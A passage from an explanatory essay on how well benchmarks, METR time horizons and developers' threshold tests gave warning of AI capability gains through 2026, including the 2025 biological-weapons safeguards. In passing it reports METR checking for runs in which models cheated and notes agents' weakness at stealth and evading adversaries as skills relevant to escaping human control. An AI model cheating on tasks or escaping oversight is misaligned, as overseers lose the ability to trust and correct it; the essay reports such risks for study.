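In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored at the top of one mathematics test and near the bottom of another. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, although they scored 90.2% and 83.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Neither benchmark alone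 would give a good idea of how able Astra is at mathematics.

More attempts can reveal some ability too weak to show up in the benchmark score. In further runs with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more of the Erdős problems, two of them in only one of three attempts. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, about ten times the cost of the benchmark run, so few outsiders could afford to look for weak ability this way.

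Suppose a developer wants warning of a dangerous ability and has a 41-problem test like the one in the worked example. If the test is too hard, so that models reach the danger level a year before they score 50%, a model at that level should score about 1.2%. It would probably solve nothing, just like a model several years weaker. If the test is too easy, so that models reach the danger level a year after they score 50%, a model at that level should score 98.8% and one three months short of it 96.4%, a difference of one problem. A developer with only this test can't show that a model is still safely below the danger level, even when it is.

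A test centred exactly on the danger level is much better, but it still shows little until the last nine months or so. A test that mixes easy and hard problems can give a developer more warning. With a steepness of 2 instead of 8, the score takes four years to climb from 10% to 90%. The drawback is lower precision, because chance alone shifts a score on 41 problems by about eight points near the middle of the range. That is less than a month of progress on the steep test and more than three months on the gradual one, so the gradual test needs many more problems to be equally precise.

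Faulty problems are especially harmful here because they hold scores below what models can actually do. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) describes an expert review of six physics benchmarks, which found that most of the audited answers marked wrong were not errors in the models' physics. After the experts corrected or excluded the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one of the tests rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. A developer watching scores level off below 50% could easily have concluded that progress had stalled.

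Such errors are hard to find in advance. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. The audit that led to the 42% figure began after OpenAI noticed more mistakes than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out suspect problems for mathematicians to check. By the time models could help find the errors, they were already scoring close to the maximum that the errors allowed.

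## Reasoning models and the change of slope in 2024

Steady progress can look like a leap on a single benchmark. But in 2024, progress also sped up on measures built to avoid this problem, at about the time OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models.

### o1 and o3

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024. Earlier models usually started answering straight away, while these reasoned in writing first, often trying several approaches and correcting mistakes. OpenAI could now also improve answers by using more computing power for reinforcement learning or for reasoning on each question. Its announcement of o1 included graphs in which accuracy on a mathematics contest rose fairly smoothly with the logarithm of the computing power used for either. The public saw a sudden jump because the first model it could use was already well up both curves.

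The step was largest on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, o1-preview scored 18%. Its successor, o3, which OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

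ARC Prize first estimated the cost of the cheaper run at about $20 a puzzle and later at about $200. Its estimate for the more expensive run rose from around $3,000 a puzzle to perhaps $30,000. The more expensive run scored 12 points higher, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

There are other reasons to discount the step a little. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on most of the test's public practice puzzles, and the version it released in April 2025 scored only 53% at its medium setting. Older models could also score well with heavy spending. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reached about 50% on the public puzzles with GPT-4o by having it write thousands of small programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. But o3 scored much higher without this procedure, so the new training method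 clearly mattered.

### How METR measures a time horizon

ARC-AGI covers one narrow skill. To find out whether AI progress in general had changed pace, researchers needed a scale for comparing models from several years. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures in human working time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The professionals have about five years of experience on average but don't know the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code would usually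 be faster.

The model then attempts the same tasks, normally six times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff also check for runs in which the model cheated. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it in this form:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a more able model, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is:

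t = 2^(α/β)

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on the forum LessWrong. Those two points are enough to work out the rest of the curve, with β at about 0.56:

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
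| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

The horizon measures task difficulty. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that GPT-5 works for two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length usually gets the same result each time it attempts a particular task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

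### From seven months to 3.6

METR's first chart, published in March 2025, covered models since 2019 and showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) repeated the analysis the following January with more long tasks. It hadn't retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it kept its old estimates for them. The doubling time for the whole period was the same 196 days, but for models from 2024 and 2025 alone it was about four months.

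In November 2026 METR enlarged the task suite again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

METR needed the larger suite because the strongest models had nearly saturated the old one. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress even at the faster rate. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really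 mean it." When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks solve this problem, but measuring how long they take humans requires more skilled labour. If four engineers each spend a working week on one task, timing it takes 160 hours, and some of the engineers may fail. Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates. So in the title of METR's write-up of the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

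### How much depends on the human times

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis in many variations to allow for the small number of human attempts, failed attempts and guessed times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

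If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down but keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace an error of that size would move the date for any given horizon by a little over four months.

However, an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, but couldn't test this without more data. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true doubling time would be shorter than 3.6 months. Estimated task times could introduce a similar error in either direction, and the November suite relies on them most for the longest tasks.

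Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others but could never fall, and fitted it to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Then they held back a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results. Their versions were more accurate than the standard one on all 12 measures they used, though most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

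The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly harder for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

The flat stretch does not undermine the change of slope, even though models crossed it at about the time in question (GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and o3 had one of 92 minutes in 2025). Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's simpler formula uses a model's results on tasks of every length, so the flat stretch has little effect on it. The published chart is a good record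 of how ability has grown over time, even if some of the minute values on it are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

Their finding is more worrying for forecasts. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate on tasks longer than the 30 hours covered by their data. If a 160-hour task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 40-hour one, a small improvement would take the model from doing a week's work to doing a month's, and nobody could have predicted this from the shorter tasks.

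### Work that is hard to check

All of METR's original tasks have answers that a program can mark. Reinforcement learning is easiest on such tasks, because training needs a score for every attempt. A faster trend on them might therefore be weak evidence of faster progress on work where success is harder to define.

METR added some of this work to its November update. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged that none of the evaluations would be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

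METR has too few judgment tasks to fit a trend, but the models' weakness on them is consistent with earlier evidence. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that AI agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. All three would matter in an attempt to escape human control, so the horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to how close models are to posing that danger.

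Ordinary work inside the companies also appears to differ from METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

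This gap is not very surprising, because METR has always said that real jobs are messier than its tasks and depend more on context. It expects horizons on different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam also compared the internal data with horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the conversion may have added some error. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would follow the benchmark about 18 months later at the current rate of doubling. It matters more that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did, because that would mean the 3.6-month doubling time does not apply to ordinary work. Four months is too short to be sure, since the benchmark horizon would only have doubled about once in that time.

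### One line or two

A shorter doubling time for recent models could mean that progress jumped once, that it became permanently faster, or that it had been accelerating gradually all along. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in April. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, where y is the metric, t is time and the other letters are constants:

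| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models and one for the rest | Can jump and change slope |
| Line with a possible bend | One line, or two that meet | Can change slope once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
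| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A curve with more constants usually fits past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the earliest few models, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated. It also tried four ways of choosing which models to include, and checked whether dropping some of the data would change which curve predicted best.

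Two separate lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On those three measures, reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast, so the data contain both a jump and a trend break. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best, and there was no sign of a change.

WeirdML, the one metric that showed no acceleration, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these, but they have aimed it at mathematics and programming, which feature heavily in the three metrics that sped up. One would expect this difference if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration and its benefits carried over only partly to other work. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the first reasoning models, which may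 have been too little to detect a change in slope.

The result is less decisive about the shape of the curve, because several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. The new pace would hold under the two-line fit but keep increasing under a hyperbola. The two-line fit also depends on hindsight, because it separates reasoning models from the rest, a distinction that turned out to matter. A forecaster in mid-2024 couldn't have fitted the second line because there were no reasoning models yet.

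### Did reasoning models cause the break?

Epoch AI has since calculated both slopes for the ECI. The best score among models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year, and the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The scores behind these slopes suggest a less clear-cut change. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus raised the record to only 126.5. Over the next year, models without reasoning gained 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The slope of 6 therefore averages a flat year and a fast one. It also depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain by about five points in either direction. A line fitted to the other nine record-setting models without reasoning rises by about 11 points a year, which isn't far below 14.

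Progress in ordinary models therefore seems to have sped up in the spring of 2024, several months before o1. When analysts fit a trend with a single bend to METR's time horizons, the bend tends to fall at about the same time, possibly because developers were already using reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics in models that did not reason at length. Epoch AI acknowledges that its division is not clean, because several related changes came within a few months: more reinforcement learning, more computing power used for each answer, and visible reasoning. The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 is strong, but there is much weaker evidence that the cause was o1's way of answering rather than the training that made it possible.

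The size of o1's jump is just as uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set an ECI record of 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6 in September. A line through the records of 2023 and 2024 rises by about 2.3 points a year and predicts 129.2 for September, which puts o1-mini just over three years ahead of the trend. A line through the 2024 records alone rises by 11.5 points a year and predicts 132.6, which puts o1-mini four months ahead. Both lines use scores that Epoch AI calculated later, and a forecaster in 2024 would have had no good way to choose between them.

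The gains that followed were at least as important as the first step. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, and o3 scored 147.1 on its release in April 2025. The record had risen by 17 points in ten months, which would have taken almost three years at 6 points a year.

### Who expected it

OpenAI had the best chance of seeing the jump coming, since it could watch scores rise during its own reinforcement learning. Outsiders mostly learned of it from the finished models. The forecaster Wildeford recalls in the essay *GPT-5* that o3's results in December 2024 went well beyond what people had expected. But outsiders had some warning, because anyone could see from o1 in September that the method worked and that OpenAI had only begun to spend heavily on it. That was three months before the o3 demonstration and seven months before the public could use o3.

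METR's first report, in March 2025, noted that horizons might have been doubling faster since 2024, but this was based on only about six recent models. By then, some forecasters had come to expect very fast progress. Greenblatt thought scaling up reinforcement learning might produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by the middle of 2025.

GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes. That was up from o3's 92 minutes 113 days earlier, a rate of one doubling every 197 days, which is almost exactly the old rate. It looked to many people as if o3 had been a one-off jump and the old trend had resumed. A reader replying to tdo called GPT-5's 80% horizon strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development within a few years.

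Greenblatt cautiously drew a similar conclusion. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He thought a single bump from o3 might explain the faster doubling in 2025, with progress since then closer to the historical average. He expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, models would reach two-week tasks at about the start of 2028. He also cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

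Progress over the next few models was faster than this forecast. By January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made that month for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised this to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would stay below about 40. Opus 4.6 was released in February with a very uncertain estimate of 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of about a working week is close to 40 hours, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

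Both forecasters knew about the faster recent trend but gave it only part of the weight. That was reasonable with a handful of noisy data points, but it led them to expect slower progress than occurred. Extending the original seven-month doubling time from o3's 92 minutes puts a 40-hour horizon in January 2028. Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time, starting from GPT-5, puts it in July 2027. GPT-6 Astra had reached about that level by September 2026, which matches a 3.6-month doubling time from o3. METR estimated that doubling time from data that included these later models, so the match is not a successful prediction. Still, anyone who had planned around the original seven-month trend would have had sixteen months less to prepare than they expected.

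## The biological-weapons thresholds of 2025 and the notice developers had

The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index track general ability, but overseers often need to know about a specific danger. The clearest public case of developers giving notice of a dangerous ability came in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI both had to judge whether their models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Both companies warned publicly that this ability was close and began strengthening their safeguards, and within five months each had released a model under its stricter protections.

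Each company had set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it would apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. OpenAI's threshold, called High, covers models that could give novices with some relevant training meaningful help in creating a biological or chemical threat.

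### The notice each company gave

The first warnings came a day apart, in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model. Deep research was a tool for long web searches, built on an early version of o3.

| Date in 2025 | Developer | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below the threshold, but there is a "substantial probability" that the next model will need ASL-3 |
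| 25 February | OpenAI | Models are "on the cusp" of High and should cross it "in the near future" |
| 22 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 comes out with ASL-3 safeguards |
| 18 June | OpenAI | Upcoming models should reach High, though o3 is still below it |
| 17 July | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent comes out with the safeguards for High |

Anthropic gave 87 days' notice. OpenAI gave 142 days' notice with its first warning and 29 days' with its second, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). OpenAI was probably already testing ChatGPT agent by then, so the second warning was closer to an announcement than a forecast.

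Both companies acted as a precaution, without establishing that their models had the ability, so these figures are not strictly warning times. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

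Anthropic also had some control over whether its forecast came true. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next most advanced model would get stronger protection, even if the company had not yet determined that the model needed it, because it wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to need several rounds of improvement. This was sensible planning, but it means the activation in May does not confirm February's forecast about the model's abilities.

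The companies had started preparing well before the public warnings. Anthropic had published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it activated them, and OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent built on more than a year of work. Three months' notice might not have been enough for a developer starting from nothing. Outsiders had only the public warnings, though some took them seriously. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a LessWrong post, concluded from the system card that "we are rapidly approaching the danger zone".

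### The evidence behind the decisions

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. For Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The earlier trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a similar design.

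| Model and participants | Average score without the model | Average score with the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. This was reasonable, given how small the groups were. Anthropic reports the averages for Opus 4 and its control group as accurate to ±13 points, but doesn't explain how it calculated that figure. Even if 13 points is the spread between participants, the interpretation that implies the smallest error in the averages, the 95% range for the ratio is about 1.8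 to 3.6.

The trial was also badly suited to showing that a model was over the upper line. Since the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans from the assisted group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. A model could meet this only if "raw uplift" means the assisted group's average score, as a similar criterion did in the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

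It is hard to tell from these trials whether the ability jumped. When Anthropic gave its warning in February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done about as well in the uplift trial as its predecessor, so there was no rising trend to extend. Deloitte then revised its grading, which lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio from about 2.1 to 1.53. Under the new grading, the ratio rose by only 0.17 in the three months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4, and at that rate it would have taken about 14 more months to reach Opus 4's ratio. But 0.17 is much smaller than the error in either ratio, and Anthropic had tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one.

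Other tests gave mixed results. On long virology tasks that models carried out alone, Anthropic took a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 and one above 80% as pointing to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on one such task. On the two tasks that Anthropic used in May, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, however, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and far below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people graded the answers. Both Sonnet models scored between 50% and 80% on the virology tasks, yet Anthropic released them without ASL-3. Its decisions therefore depended on an overall judgement, which drew partly on reports from outside testers that Opus 4 behaved "qualitatively differently" from earlier models.

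OpenAI had less direct evidence about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The model did no better than its predecessors on 350 virology questions, on which even GPT-4o had beaten the human average of 40%. It set a record on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates.

The biosecurity group SecureBio also gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5. If the questions were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get four or more about 5% of the time. Seven experts then each spent three to five hours using a version without safeguards. They thought it could considerably help people with laboratory experience, but it still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

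OpenAI called the improvement incremental. It argued that each recent gain might look minor by itself, but several together could take a model over the threshold. This is a problem on a smooth trend because reviewers who compare each model only with the one before it may never see a change large enough to worry them.

The two companies' warnings were not fully independent, since both companies had used virology questions written by SecureBio. If those questions overstate practical ability, they would have led both companies to overestimate it.

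### Ruling an ability out and ruling it in

Most of Anthropic's tests were meant to show that a model was below the threshold. A model that fails questions about basic laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through a whole project. Passing those questions is much weaker evidence of danger, because a real attempt also requires hands-on skill, materials and persistence. Showing that a model is above the threshold takes harder tests, usually trials with people. As models improve, they pass the easy tests before anyone has finished the hard ones, and in the meantime the developer can't tell whether a model is above the threshold.

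Both companies had reached this stage by 2025. Anthropic had stopped using one set of laboratory questions to rule out danger because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored too high, and its models had already outscored the average expert on SecureBio's virology test. Unlike saturation on FrontierMath, saturation on these tests forced a decision about safeguards. The dates in May and July therefore mark roughly when the tests could no longer rule out danger. A model may have gained the dangerous ability long after those dates, or it may have had it earlier, since OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model could do with better prompting or tools.

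The question was still open nine months later. In February 2026, explaining a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

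The same difficulty has appeared outside biology. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but found it increasingly hard to rule this out without subjective assessments. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that its precautions would not depend on those assessments alone.

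### How much margin the frameworks allow

A developer that tests its models at intervals must also allow for a model crossing a threshold between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods, so a method that halves the computing power needed for a given result counts as a doubling. The policy also called for a buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still at least a sixfold rise in effective compute away from being dangerous.

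This works on a smooth trend. Suppose a model is just outside the buffer and raises no alarm. After a fourfold rise it is still below the dangerous level by a factor of about 1.5, and the next test catches it. The time that remains depends on how quickly effective compute grows and how often the developer tests. These are the shortest notice periods for three invented growth rates:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow sixfold | Shortest notice, testing every three months | Shortest notice, testing every six months |
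|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9.3 months | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 30-fold | 6.3 months | 3.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 100-fold | 4.7 months | 1.7 months | 1.1 months |

At the two faster rates, a fourfold rise triggers a test before six months have passed, so the last column never reaches zero.

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, after completing a round of tests three days late. It argued that rushed tests would be less thorough. It also disclosed that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead, and thought this posed little risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

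The margin therefore depends on scores rising smoothly, even though it is meant to guard against sudden jumps. If scores for a dangerous ability stayed at chance until late, as MMLU scores did in Du and colleagues' experiments, a model six times below the threshold might show no sign of it. Snell and colleagues' finetuning method can predict when some flat scores will rise, but not as far ahead as a sixfold margin requires.

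New tools can also improve a model without any more pretraining. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent, which is in the same family as o3, performed at about o3's level on tasks that gained little from searching and combining sources, so its extra ability in biology seems to have come largely from its tools. A rule based on computing power alone could miss such a gain. Regular tests would eventually detect it, but if a developer added a tool just after one test, the gain could go unmeasured until the next.

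Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, uses early-warning tests with alert levels set below the point of danger. The company aims to set each level low enough that a model that doesn't trigger it in one round of testing won't become dangerous before the next. In the first version, it aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of finetuning progress. Like Anthropic's buffer, these alert levels give good notice if scores rise gradually, but none if scores stay flat until the dangerous ability appears.

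Biology may suit early-warning tests because a weapons project involves many steps, most of which can go wrong. If a project had ten independent steps and a person had a 70% chance of succeeding at each, the whole project would succeed about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it would succeed about 35% of the time. The chance of completing the project could therefore rise steeply while performance on each step improved steadily, as with exact-match scoring in arithmetic. Tests of single steps would show the improvement early, but not when the whole project became feasible, especially if one step remained a bottleneck.

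Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relied on a retesting interval in 2025. Less than three months passed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, so a six-month rule alone would not have required a test in time. But Anthropic tests frontier models before release, and it had tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during development. OpenAI also tests for dangerous abilities during training. Testing during development and before release probably protects better against a jump than a fixed interval does, provided the tests can detect the ability.

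By 2026 Anthropic had changed its approach. Version 3.0 of its policy introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover its models' abilities, the threats they pose and the safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six, so on a smooth trend each report should still describe the latest models fairly well. If abilities jump, the important provision is the one for updates between reports, which Anthropic refined in May. The research organisation GovAI thinks the reports increase transparency, but notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

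### Did the companies act too early?

A sceptic could argue that both companies warned of a danger they had not found. Opus 4's uplift was below the limit Anthropic had set for acceptable risk, and every participant in the trial made critical errors. ChatGPT agent did worse than the median scientist on laboratory protocols. Anthropic doesn't know how uplift in a written exercise translates to the real world, and OpenAI concedes that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions". The precautions also burden legitimate researchers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35% of the material that OpenAI's monitor flagged as dangerous was not dangerous. OpenAI accepted these false alarms so that the monitor would catch more of the dangerous material.

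OpenAI replies that waiting for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards are sufficient would be unacceptable. Leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would do far more harm than adding them to a safe one. If it would do a thousand times as much harm, and the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth having once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in a thousand. Anthropic can also remove the safeguards if it later concludes that Opus 4 is below the threshold. In 2026 it reported that ASL-3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost.

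The sceptic is right about the evidence, but OpenAI's reply is convincing for safeguards that burden developers this little. It also fits the original purpose of the thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, gives its first goal as making developers work urgently on reducing risk. Anthropic credits its policy with doing this for ASL-3. The argument is harder to apply to more burdensome measures, such as halting development, because a false alarm would do far more harm.

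Weak evidence was a bigger problem in persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would lead governments and other developers to act too. In 2026 it acknowledged that its uncertainty had made for "a weak external case". Few other developers had comparable evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven leading developers, lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

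## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump above trend in April 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's recent models passed almost all of its automated tests of AI research, so it could no longer use those tests to show that a model was below its threshold. The threshold covered models that could replace its research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress by automating research. Anthropic began instead to measure how fast its models were improving overall, since AI could hardly be doubling the pace of progress if that pace had not risen at all. The first model it checked this way, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above the old trend. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave access only to selected partners, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

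### The score on Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos introduces the Anthropic ECI (AECI), a version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic applied Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks were Anthropic's own. Only a few results link the two sets, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores.

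To look for a change of pace, Anthropic kept only the Claude models that had set a new record, then fitted a line that could bend once, at a chosen model. The result depended heavily on which model it chose:

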